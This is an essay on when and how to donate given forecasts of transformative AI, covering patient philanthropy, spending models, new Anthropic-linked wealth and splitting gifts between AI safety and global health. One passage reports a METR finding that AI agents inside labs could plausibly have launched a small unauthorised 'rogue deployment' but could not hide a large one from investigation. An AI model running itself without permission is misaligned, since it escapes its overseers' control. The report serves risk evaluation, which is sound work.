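Unlike a skill, money usually grows while its owner waits to use it. If the donor invests the $200,000 at a return of 5% a year after inflation, it will grow to about $255,000 in five years. By then the donor should also know more about which organisations do good work.

A gift made now may achieve more by 2031 than $255,000 given then, if it pays for an organisation's first recruiter or for results that persuade other funders to join in. Transformative AI may also arrive before the donor has given anything. If money became useless at that point, Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years would cut the expected value of waiting to about $204,000, barely more than the donor has today. If money became useless once AI research was automated, Greenblatt's 50% chance of that would cut it to about $128,000, and the donor would need a return of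 about 15% a year to break even.

### Patient philanthropy

The argument for waiting is older than the current worry about AI. Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist, is the best-known advocate of patient philanthropy, which means investing money for years or generations before giving it away. At 5% a year, a fund grows about 130-fold in a century. In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell argued that this growth, and the knowledge people gain in the meantime, outweigh the risk of losing the money or of society's values changing. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects that poor people who receive cash today could put it in an index fund themselves and earn 7% a year. If most of them would rather spend it, the money is presumably worth more to them now.

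This debate is mostly about poverty and is hard to extend to AI. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) changes over time.

Timing also depends on what other funders do. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two funders of the same cause, one of whom discounts future benefits at a higher rate. In the simplest version, this impatient funder pays for everything up to some date, and the patient funder pays for everything after it. Early gifts from the patient funder would add little, because the impatient one is already spending more than the patient one thinks wise. If impatient funders hold most of a cause's money, a law that makes a small patient funder pay out a minimum share each year is almost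 as bad for that funder as losing its whole budget.

Donors differ in patience. Of 377 effective altruists who answered a survey question Trammell requested, 44% gave future benefits the same weight as present ones, and 10% discounted them by 5% a year or more. Trammell's result gives a patient donor with little money a reason to save while bigger donors spend. The largest AI fortunes are still mostly unspent, so in AI safety the same reasoning may favour giving now.

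### Three models with an unknown deadline

Trammell's funders have unlimited time. Other models add a date, unknown in advance, when AI transforms the world.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models all AI safety donors as one fund that decides once a decade how much to spend on research. In the model, everyone dies if too little research has been done when AGI arrives; otherwise, the fund can spend whatever it has left on a flourishing world. If the median date for AGI is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5% of the money a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that. If the median is around 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year, and if it is a century away, the fund spends nothing for 50 years.

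A spending rate of five per cent is low for a fund that may have ten years to prevent extinction. This is mainly because, in the model, leftover money still has value after AGI. An earlier version counted only the chance of extinction and produced much faster spending, in some cases using up the whole fund at a certain point. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly, at any scale, so organisations never need time to grow and an early gift can't build anything that later gifts rely on.

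*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, a 2026 post by someone who made a large sum at a technology startup, starts from the opposite assumption, that money will be worthless after AI transforms the world. The writer can't tell whether early gifts or better-informed later ones do more good, so they want to give the same amount every year until that transformation. That means giving 20% of the money each year if the transformation is five years away, or 10% if it is ten years away.

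A donor who thinks those dates equally likely can follow one plan with each half of the money. With $200,000, that means giving $30,000 a year (15% of the total) for five years, with $20,000 coming from one half and $10,000 from the other, and then $10,000 a year (5%) for the next five. If transformative AI arrives after five years, the remaining $50,000 is useless. If the donor instead uses a full probability distribution with a median of seven years, the first year's gift is about 20% and later ones shrink. The writer recommends redoing the calculation before each gift, since every year without transformative AI changes the forecast.

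The rule leaves out investment returns, and readers disagreed about how much that matters. The writer usually assumes 5% a year, which is too little to change the result much. A commenter thought 50–100% a year was reasonable for funds that bet on AI. AI and its suppliers make up about 3% of the world's capital, and if that share grew to nearly 100% within about a decade, their value would rise about 30-fold. A reply pointed out that other investors can see the same past results, so prices should already reflect them. A 30-fold rise over ten years is also about 41% a year, below the commenter's range, and some of it would come from new investment in the industry, which doesn't enrich existing shareholders.

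Even high returns wouldn't make a donor who follows this rule wait. At a 5% annual return, $200,000 pays for ten equal annual gifts of about $25,000, starting today. At 50%, it pays for ten of about $68,000. The first gift is larger because the remaining money grows faster. The rule therefore can't be used to test the main argument for waiting, which is that a dollar given later may do far more good.

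*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) has the most detailed of these models. A single funder spends money on research into making AI safe and on influence over the people who develop it. Both lose value over time, and influence loses half of its value in about three years. Extra money also buys less and less, so doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more research. As spending grows, the chance of AI going well rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The model gives no value to leftover money. The table shows roughly how much of its money the funder should spend each year until 2030, depending on when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make AI safe.

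| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were then spending at most 3% of their money a year. When the problem is difficult, funders should spend quickly if AGI is near but slowly if it is far off, because a distant AGI gives them time to save enough to reach the level where extra spending helps most. For the same reason, a funder with ten times as much money should spend a much larger share of it now.

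Cook chose values for the model's roughly 40 inputs, thinking about each for at least five minutes but sometimes no longer. The model largely ignores research funded by others. A commenter on the forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that spending always peaked after the most likely date for AGI, and asked whether this showed the model was wrong. Spending can peak that late if the money grows faster than the probability of AGI falls, but a donor who thinks 2028 is the most likely year may reasonably doubt a plan that spends the most in the 2030s.

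Cook and Corlouer also treated growth in donations as steady, although they knew much of it comes from new donors with large fortunes. More than half of the $32 billion they estimated for effective altruist donors in October 2022 belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the next month.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill thinks money will be more useful after AI takes off than before. He told his colleague Tom Davidson in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, that donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. He therefore thinks large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion.

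As he and Taylor had argued, donors could spend much faster if AI systems did the work that charities now struggle to hire people for, such as work on computer security, pandemic defences or neglected questions in ethics. Donors who adapted faster than governments and other large institutions might find exceptional bargains for a while. They might also pay for ordinary people to get medical, financial and strategic advice that only a small elite could otherwise afford.

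MacAskill and Davidson discussed several problems with this plan. New donors might already have paid for the best projects, and too much money might attract grifters. A donor's values might also change over years of saving, so they considered handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. MacAskill worried that learning to give well on a large scale might require years of real-world trial and error, which no amount of AI labour could shorten.

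The best-known number from this argument comes from a draft that MacAskill showed to a few people, in which a large donor might give away about 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029. In late November 2026, Forethought's *William MacAskill* page still didn't list the draft among its articles. MacAskill doesn't think donors should stop giving now, and he sees good opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

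According to Forethought, the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This is probably because someone with $10 billion would soon run out of excellent projects, while $200,000 fits easily into the opportunities MacAskill already sees. The commenter who expected returns of 50–100% also said that people who aren't very wealthy find it hard to get into the funds that have earned such returns.

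### The reply from Manifund

Manifund, which raises and distributes money for charitable projects, replied in August. In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) argued that a large donor should give away 30–50% before the end of 2029. Manifund would gain from faster giving, and Carol N names Manifund's grant programme as one possible use for $100 million, so it is worth judging the arguments separately from their source.

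Carol N's main argument for giving now is that other donors who expect transformative AI already hold AI investments, many of them in Anthropic and OpenAI. If a donor's impact depends on their share of all giving, waiting could reduce it. A gift of $1 billion this year might be half of the total. If the donor waited until that money had grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others plan to give would also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's share would be about 1%.

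In this model the size of the return makes no difference, because it raises everyone's wealth in the same proportion. If AI shares rose a hundredfold, the donor's share would still be about 1%. But the result depends on the $100 billion figure, and much of that money will go to global health, science and other causes. If only $4 billion a year went to the donor's problem, it would grow to $40 billion, and the donor would be giving a fifth of the total. That is still less than half, so waiting would be the worse choice unless a given share of the money did much more good later.

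Carol N also thinks organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that funders need time to learn from their mistakes. MacAskill said the best use of money now will often be to prepare for faster, better giving later. Carol N agrees, but thinks most ordinary grants already do that because they help organisations grow. The disagreement about what to fund this year may therefore be smaller than the two percentages suggest. Some projects also can't wait for cheap AI labour. One commenter gave the examples of growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories, which would be most useful if finished before AI raised the risk of war or a pandemic.

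A commenter on Carol N's post quoted Mowshowitz, who called MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz argued that by the time the money has grown, either humanity will already have lost or there will be plenty of funding and the best opportunities will be gone. He also objected that investing in AI speeds up the danger.

Carol N traced the dispute to different views of what is at stake. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value, as his estimates in Forethought's leverage note implied, so steering towards a very good one may matter more than preventing extinction. Donors who agree have a reason to keep money for the period when people decide what to do with AI, while those who mainly want humanity to survive until then have to give earlier.

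### From 5% to 50%

A simple model can estimate how much a large donor, acting alone, should spend now and how much they should save for the intelligence explosion. Suppose that doubling the spending in either period achieves 23% more, as in Cook and Corlouer's model of research. If the savings grow tenfold and spending is equally effective in both periods, the donor should still spend about 27% now, because the first dollars spent in each period do the most good. If there is a 50% chance that the savings will be useless by then, the donor should spend about half now. The model therefore gives Manifund's 30–50% if money is somewhat less useful later.

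To reach 5%, the same spending has to achieve about four times as much during the explosion on top of tenfold growth, or about twice as much on top of hundredfold growth. That is not an extreme assumption if AI systems can do the work of scarce experts, but it is a lot to assume if people may have little control over events by then, or if the work needs organisations that nobody has built.

For a small donor, other people's spending matters more. If output rises by 23% with each doubling, the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to total spending to the power of 0.7. Saving is then better only if

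(growth of savings) × (how many times as effective the same spending is later) > (growth of other donors' spending on the problem)^0.7

The table shows how many times as effective later spending has to be for saving to break even.

| Growth in other donors' spending | If savings grow 1.2-fold | If savings grow 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 100-fold | 21 | 2.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 105 | 13 |

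Savings that earn 5% a year grow about 1.2-fold in four years. The bottom row shows Carol N's example, in which other donors' giving grows from $1 billion to $1 trillion. If spending on the problem grows only tenfold, a donor who can get a tenfold return should save, even if later spending is half as effective. The donor with $200,000 in ordinary investments should give now unless later spending is at least four times as effective.

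The calculation leaves out the growth of organisations, which favours giving earlier, and the value of better information, which favours waiting. It also assumes that savings and other donors' wealth grow separately, when both will probably depend on how well AI companies do. Savings in AI shares would grow most when other donors were rich and an extra dollar mattered least. After a crash in AI shares, other donors would have less to give, so savings in other assets would be most useful then.

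### New money from AI companies

Eight months before Manifund, Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of engineered pandemics, made the argument about rival donors as it applies to ordinary savers. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025), he imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give all of it now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's budget this year but only 1% next year. To add 9% next year, it would have to grow to more than $900,000.

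Charities need to be able to use the new money, and one that can hire its first managers this year may be able to use millions in 2028. Kaufman regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before a large foundation began to fund it. But he acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, or that its employees might be unable to sell shares for a long time or might prefer other causes.

When Kaufman wrote, people were discussing a valuation of about $300 billion for Anthropic, and traders on a prediction market expected it to go public around June 2027. Michael Dickens, a commenter, guessed a 30% chance that it would list by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance that it would never list. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and listed the next month at $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity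 at $112 billion. In February, when the company was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* had estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion.

The pledge roughly tripled in value in nine months. This supports MacAskill's point about returns, since a founder who had sold and given early would have had much less to give. It also supports Kaufman's, because other donors' wealth grew far faster than ordinary savings.

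Little of this money has reached charities so far. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Takvim's *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı* (2026) reports that the founders' pledge is not legally binding, according to the company's listing documents. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, Anthropic is setting up the fund as a company it owns, so the fund avoids the minimum yearly payout that American law requires of private foundations.

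The largest unknown is how fast donors will give. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held in July, Alexander Berger estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic had about $400 billion for philanthropy. Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety and global health, thought that giving away 10% of this a year, or $40 billion, was "not a crazy assumption". The political theorist Rob Reich replied that in earlier waves of new wealth, even the rich gave only 1–1.5% a year. At that rate, these donors would give $4–6 billion a year.

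Reich criticizes donor-advised funds, accounts that give a donor the whole tax benefit at once but have no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger answered that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich replied that many accounts could still pay out almost nothing. He also thought that people who expect AGI soon should give quickly, because a world of abundance would have less need for charity. MacAskill has a similar view of AGI but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about when to give.

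Large funders may also remove the advantage of giving early. Commenting on Kaufman's post, Grilo estimated that donors linked to effective altruism gave about $900 million a year. If Coefficient Giving expected that to rise tenfold, it should already be bringing its own spending forward until a dollar does as much good this year as next. There is some sign that it is doing so. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, to $1 billion, and Berger said it wanted to spend faster because of the expected new money. But a big funder can only do this for projects it knows about and likes, so a small donor still has an advantage with new or little-known organisations.

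The argument also applies only to charities that will receive the new money. Another commenter, David Manheim, doubted that Anthropic's listing would help campaigns to pause AI, so donors to those campaigns have less reason to hurry.

### Giving 81% of a year's income

Kaufman followed his own advice. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026), he reported that his household had given about half of its income every year since 2014, but gave 81% in 2025. It gave $142,488 out of an income of $176,400 and took $72,000 from savings to do so. He gave more partly because of the expected Anthropic money, but more because he thinks these are the critical years for keeping the arrival of very powerful AI from being disastrous.

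He thinks long-term savings will be mostly useless if AI goes very badly, and that his family won't need them if it goes very well, because the world will be so rich. The savings will improve his family's life only if AI turns out not to be a big deal, which he thinks is increasingly unlikely. He plans to give away his remaining savings outside retirement accounts by 2028 and to stop adding to those accounts.

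His own forecast for 2028 is more varied. He gives about 10% to disaster, 10% to a very good outcome, 35% to a strange world that is neither, and 45% to a world that hasn't changed much. Savings could matter a great deal in the strange world. If AI pushed wages down, as happens in Epoch AI's model once no tasks need people, investments might be a household's only income. Kaufman doubted that having moderately more savings would make much difference in a bad future that people survive.

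Kaufman can afford to be wrong. Even after paying off the house, his family would have about $1 million, which could provide roughly $40,000 a year at a 4% withdrawal rate, and it also receives $57,600 a year in rent. At the same rate, the donor's whole $200,000 would provide $8,000 a year. Arguments about timing therefore apply only to the part of the $200,000 that the donor can afford to lose for good. Kaufman also gives far less than he used to, because he left a technology company for a nonprofit. In 2021 he gave $400,000 out of an income of $782,000, according to his *Donations* page. He thinks the move was well worth it, because many projects need people more than money.

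### Evidence that could change the answer

The most useful test would be whether AI can replace scarce staff in the work donors pay for. In 2027 a funder could give several human teams and one or two people directing AI agents the same budget for the same kind of research or policy analysis, then have experts judge the results without knowing who produced them. If the people directing agents did four times as much useful work for the money, and kept doing so as the budgets grew, MacAskill's 5% would become much easier to defend. If their advantage disappeared with larger budgets, that would suggest that giving well takes time even when labour is cheap.

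Coefficient Giving could estimate how much early gifts compound by comparing organisations it narrowly decided to fund between 2015 and 2020 with similar ones it narrowly rejected, looking at what each had achieved and raised from other donors by 2026. If the funded organisations grew by more than 5% a year relative to the others, early gifts would have beaten ordinary investments. Beating AI shares would have required much faster growth.

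Neither study would show whether people will still be in control when the savings are ready to spend, or how much better one future in which humanity survives could be than another. Donors who disagree about those questions could accept all the evidence and still choose different times to give.

The size of the new giving will be clearer soon, because most Anthropic employees will be able to sell their shares from spring 2027. If the founders gave away 10% of their pledge in a year, that would be about $11 billion, 12 times Grilo's estimate of all giving connected with effective altruism. If they gave away 1.5%, it would be about $1.7 billion, less than twice that estimate. In that case, giving early would have much less of an advantage, and some charities that had expanded in expectation of the money would be short of funds. A donor who had kept some money back could then help fund them.

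## How to divide donations between early and late payoffs

Suppose the donor has decided to give away $40,000 of the $200,000 this year. The money could pay for safety tests whose results governments will read next spring, for training people who will be senior in the 2030s, or for mosquito nets that protect children within months.

### When different gifts pay off

In AI safety, the gifts that pay off soonest support tests of current systems and work on current laws. METR estimated in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that its risk assessment work could use about $5 million in 2026. By May 2026 it had published its first Frontier Risk Report, based on access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without permission, but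 couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation (*Progress Report*, 2026). It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so a later report would have been less useful. Lobbying groups such as the AI Policy Network can also have an effect within a year or two.

Training programmes take longer. Someone who starts a MATS fellowship next year might be doing independent research by 2029 and supervising others by 2031. Building a field in a new country usually takes more than five years. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving listed policy work in "important but currently neglected countries" first among the gaps for which it rarely receives promising applications. Basic research can be just as slow. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announced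 $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on rigorous methods of alignment.

The table applies Ord's calculation for a new book to each kind of gift, using both his forecast and Greenblatt's. It assumes that a gift has its whole effect in the year shown.

| What the gift pays for | Example | Years to payoff | Value kept (Ord) | Value kept (Greenblatt) |
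|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and policy | METR, AI Policy Network | 1 | 96% | 87% |
| Training | MATS, BlueDot | 4 | 84% | 57% |
| Field-building abroad, basic research | Resolution | 8 | 67% | 33% |
| Quick help outside AI | Mosquito nets | 1 | 96% | 87% |

An eight-year project therefore has to be about 1.4 times as good as a one-year project on Ord's forecast and 2.6 times as good on Greenblatt's. Neither figure rules out slow projects, but an eight-year project that is twice as good would be good enough only on Ord's forecast.

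### A large funder and a gift of $1,000

Most projects have diminishing returns because they do the most valuable work first. A large funder should therefore spread its money until the last dollar does equal good everywhere, since otherwise it could help more people by moving some of the money. Coefficient Giving applies this rule to its own grants.

Suppose a funder has $10 million to divide between two projects, one quick and one slow. The good done by an extra dollar is proportional to a project's score divided by its budget, so every doubling of the budget adds the same benefit. The quick project scores 4. The slow one would score 9 if it were sure to finish in time, but scores 6 if the risk of finishing too late leaves it with 67% of that value. The funder does the most good by giving $4 million to the quick project and $6 million to the slow one, because an extra dollar then does equal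 good in either (4 ÷ 4 = 6 ÷ 6). Moving $1 million in either direction would lose about as much benefit as cutting the total budget by $200,000.

Suppose someone then adds $1,000. If they share the funder's forecast, it makes no difference which project gets the money. If they share Greenblatt's, the slow project scores only 3, so an extra dollar does 4 ÷ 4 = 1 unit of good in the quick project and 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 in the slow one. The whole $1,000 should go to the quick project, since splitting it equally would lose a quarter of the benefit. The quick project remains the better choice until its budget doubles to $8 million, so the same advice applies to anyone giving less than $4 million.

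A funder who adopted Greenblatt's forecast before giving anything would put $5.7 million into the quick project and $4.3 million into the slow one. Switching to that forecast moves only 17% of the large funder's money, but all of the small donor's. Ord can therefore consistently want the community as a whole to cover every plausible period while many of its members each give to one project. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across possible arrival dates.

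The advice fails if thousands of small donors follow it without knowing about each other, since together they could give more than $4 million. Giving through a shared fund solves this, because its managers can see the total.

### Good reasons to split a small gift

Being unsure which project is better isn't enough to justify splitting a donation. Even if the estimates are shaky, a donor whose best guess is that a dollar does 1.2 units of good in one project and 1 in the other should expect an even split to do 1.1 units per dollar, which is less than giving everything to the first project.

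Uncertainty about how much more money a project can use does matter. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, written by the fund's staff, says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs at all. If a pilot needs exactly that, a donor with $40,000 should give the other $15,000 elsewhere. A donor who suspects that two projects each have a funding gap of about $20,000 also has good reason to fund both.

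Learning about an organisation is a weaker reason to divide donations. A small gift may make a donor follow its work more closely, but the donor can often learn as much without giving. The Transformative AI Fund has promised public quarterly reports, and METR offers extra information to people considering a donation. Earlier commitments are a better reason. A malaria charity may have hired staff because a donor promised three years of support, and a new forecast about AI doesn't cancel that promise.

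Legal limits on campaign gifts force some donors to split their money, even if they think election campaigns are the best use for all of it. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a 2026 post that urges donors to fund political work, reports that a political committee for Anthropic employees accepts at most $5,000 per person a year. Only citizens and permanent residents can give to American campaigns, and their gifts are public. Small gifts to an advocacy group can also help by showing politicians that many people support it. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports that the Secure AI Project wants more individual donors "at any amount" for this reason.

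Some donors split their donations to be sure of having some effect, which is a separate and more disputed motive. Others earmark a gift for work that produces results quickly, but this may change nothing, because the charity can respond by moving its own money to slower work.

### What is short of money in 2026

AI safety as a whole has far more money than it did a year ago. The 11 funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, although the totals count some money twice. Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than $1 billion, and it committed $352 million in August. It said that staff time was the main limit on its impact and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

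A Coefficient Giving team leader made the same point in May. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person much of the money would sit unused for another year. A commenter who has recommended grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe and could name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each make good use of another $10 million.

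The team leader gave four reasons why a good organisation might still need money:

- It wants a variety of funders, and money from other sources is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and nobody has had time to check them.
- It is waiting for a decision on a larger grant.

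An outsider may also be unaware that the organisation has just received a huge grant. A small donor can help in the first, third and fourth cases, but in the second the donor would be paying for work that an informed funder thinks is a poorer use of money. So it is worth asking an organisation which case it is in, as well as whether it needs money.

Other grantmakers see different bottlenecks. The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has backed small AI safety projects since 2017, gave more weight in *Closing the LTFF* to people's ability to notice important ideas others have overlooked than to hours for evaluating grants. The Transformative AI Fund, which is taking over much of the LTFF's work, thinks the field lacks organisations and founders.

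All three groups agree that money generally isn't the scarcest resource, but small early grants may be an exception. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. The average was about $42,000, close to the donor's gift for this year. Its successor started with about $1 million, and its managers think they could spend several times that. A gift of $40,000 would increase the successor's budget by 4% and Coefficient Giving's by 0.004%. The successor's managers expect most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. They are raising money, so they have a reason to describe the funding gap as large. They also argue that they hear about more projects than most individuals do, but accept that a well-connected donor may find something better.

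Political advocacy is the other likely exception. The post urging donors to fund it says the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million. Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to MATS alone in the same year. Many foundations can't easily pay for lobbying, and some funders that can are afraid for their reputations, but individual donors face neither problem.

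The comparison with technology companies is weak evidence, because they also lobby on tax, privacy and competition. A more useful piece of evidence is a comment under the post from someone in Britain with five or six years of lobbying experience, who had looked for AI safety jobs for 6 to 12 months without finding an employer and had seen only one or two openings. Technical research has the opposite problem, because employers have money but can't find the right people. The comment is only one case, and not every advocacy group is short of money. The list of recommendations for individual donors describes several groups as actively looking for funds, but describes an extra donation to Encode as less valuable because of a large grant it had already received.

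US tax rules also favour charitable gifts over political ones. Suppose a donor earns $200,000, itemises deductions and pays tax at 24% on the last dollars earned. A $40,000 gift to a research charity is deductible above the first 0.5% of income, which is $1,000, so it saves $9,360 in tax and costs the donor $30,640. A lobbying group, whose donors get no deduction, has to do about 1.3 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

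### Would more money help METR?

In May, Todd told 80,000 Hours that METR had "like 30 amazing projects" but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. Even at two a quarter, finishing them would take almost four years. Money can shorten that time only by bringing in people or computing power, and Todd thought it would bring in both.

Barnes, METR's founder, mostly agrees. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, she called hiring researchers and engineers the central constraint, and added that a lack of money limits hiring "to some degree" because AI companies offer the same people very high pay. METR's June report gives some evidence that donations help. In the previous few months, METR had hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and several contractors who became full-time staff, and it credited both donors and strong interest from candidates.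 It is impossible to say how much the money contributed without knowing how many people would have joined for lower pay.

If a researcher costs METR $500,000 a year (an invented figure), $40,000 pays for about a month of one person's work. That is a useful gift if METR is losing candidates over pay, but a poor one if it can already afford everyone it wants. The donor could ask METR how many people turned down offers last year because of the salary.

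Where the donor works matters too. METR no longer accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies, though Barnes's appeal had allowed some. Much of the new money for AI safety is likely to come from those employees, so METR needs outside donors more than most organisations in the field do, and those donors have less reason to give before Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. One person who replied to Barnes still thought that individuals could probably do more good by funding lobbying groups, which many institutions can't support.

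### Global health and animal welfare

Todd has noticed that many people think AI is the most important problem but donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. He thinks it makes sense to work on one cause and donate to another only if the value of people and money differs very sharply between the two causes. But many donors chose global health or animal welfare deliberately and don't intend to switch.

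In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025), a biologist weighing gifts to global health, argues for giving generously now because later help will be of little use whether superintelligence goes horribly or wonderfully. Kaufman made much the same argument about savings. CalebMaresca replied that AI might make human work nearly worthless, leaving billions of people in need and savings more valuable than ever. Because there are arguments on both sides, some donors give half of each year's donation at once and save the rest for one larger gift, which may be enough for a charity to hire someone.

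Short timelines also favour quick help over slow help within global health. Cook modelled this in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*. When he moved the median date for AGI to 2030, the best plan was to spend more on fast-acting programmes, though he recommended only a modest change. The size of the effect depends on the programme. Suppose a programme raises people's incomes by the same amount every year for 40 years, and extra income stops mattering when transformative AI arrives. If the yearly chance of arrival stayed at the level implied by Ord's 20% over five years, the programme would keep about 46% of its value. On Greenblatt's forecast it would keep 17%.

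Saving a child's life this year is harder to discount. The child would still die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but a commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* thought that people alive today might live well past 100 if AI goes well. Short timelines therefore favour giving infants in Burkina Faso azithromycin, an antibiotic that cut child deaths by about 14% in a large trial, over a programme that mainly raises their earnings as adults. They also weaken the case for slow medical research, which may finish too late and which AI may later do more cheaply.

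Someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation wrote in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?* that AGI timelines "don't matter" day to day. This was about running the programme, but donors can reach a similar conclusion because bed nets already work quickly.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in this part of global health, also takes AI into account. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) names rapid AI progress as a secondary reason for the increase, because safe transformative AI could make the world so rich that it needs less aid. GiveWell lowered its standard this year from eight times its benchmark to six, so the least effective grant it will now make does about a quarter less good per dollar than before. In July, however, GiveWell (2026) wrote that needs still far exceeded the funds it expected to raise.

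*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) advises people who give thousands of dollars to stay with GiveWell, and people who give millions to build other organisations that can use next year's money. The writer discloses running a health fund that could benefit from this advice. The donor's $40,000 is closer to the first group. A 25% fall matters only if another charity was already almost as good.

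Donors to animal welfare have less reason to assume that their help will stop mattering after transformative AI. CalebMaresca pointed out that the future might go well for people but badly for animals, which could then need as much help as before. So a short timeline supports both quick relief for farmed animals and work on laws and attitudes that might last into that future.

*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026) argues that people who make grants in other causes should take AI forecasts more seriously. A commenter found it strange to do that without reconsidering whether to stay in those causes at all. The case for switching to AI safety doesn't depend on caring about future generations. Coefficient Giving estimates that slightly more than $1 billion of its past funding for GiveWell's programmes saved over 100,000 lives, or about $10,000 each. At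 that price, the $1.8 billion going to AI safety this year would save 180,000 people, about one in 44,000 of the world's population, if it went to those programmes instead. If the AI money lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one in 44,000, its average dollar saves more people alive today, in expectation, than a dollar spent on those programmes.

The donor's extra dollar may do much less than the average dollar. If it does a hundredth as much, this year's spending would have to lower the risk by about one in 440. Some spending may also make things worse. A commenter on the grantmaker post thought Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight. No trial can measure these effects, but researchers have tested nets and azithromycin many times. A donor who thinks extra AI safety money probably does nothing, or may do harm, can believe in short timelines and still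 give everything to GiveWell.

Jackson Wagner, replying to ScienceMon, found both choices frustrating, since moving to AI safety means giving up any special ability to judge charities. Splitting the money equally seemed only a little better to him. He suggested looking for projects in between, such as campaigns to get AI-developed medicines to poor countries quickly, or to reduce the risk of war between countries competing over AI. This middle option could be the best of the three for a biologist who gives to health, who may be able to judge a campaign for faster clinical trials much better than research on AI alignment. But a compromise isn't always a better use of money than either extreme.

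## Is it reasonable to want to make the difference oneself?

Suppose the donor gives half of this year's $40,000 to AI safety and half to mosquito nets, to be sure of having helped someone. Donors can have practical reasons to split a gift, such as a charity that needs only $20,000, but this reason is about the donor's own record of helping people. The student may feel something similar when choosing between a job with small, visible results and one that will very probably change nothing.

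Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Thomas conclude in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022; final version in *Philosophical Studies*, 2024) that some common forms of this desire are not a form of benevolence. They define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one outcome to another exactly when it is better. Someone who wants to make a difference prefers the outcome to which they contribute more. Two people who want the world to be better share a goal, but if each wants to be the one who improves it, their goals differ and they may get in each other's way.

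### Who jumps in?

In the paper's first example, Abdullah and Jacinta are passing a pond when they see a child in danger of drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah is better placed. Jacinta wants to do good, so she jumps in before he can.

Her direct causal impact is large, because she pulls a child out of the water. Her counterfactual impact, which the paper calls difference-making in the "outcome-comparison" sense, is zero at best, because Abdullah would have saved the child if she hadn't. It is negative if her slower rescue leaves the child worse off. Greaves and colleagues think a benevolent person should care only about counterfactual impact.

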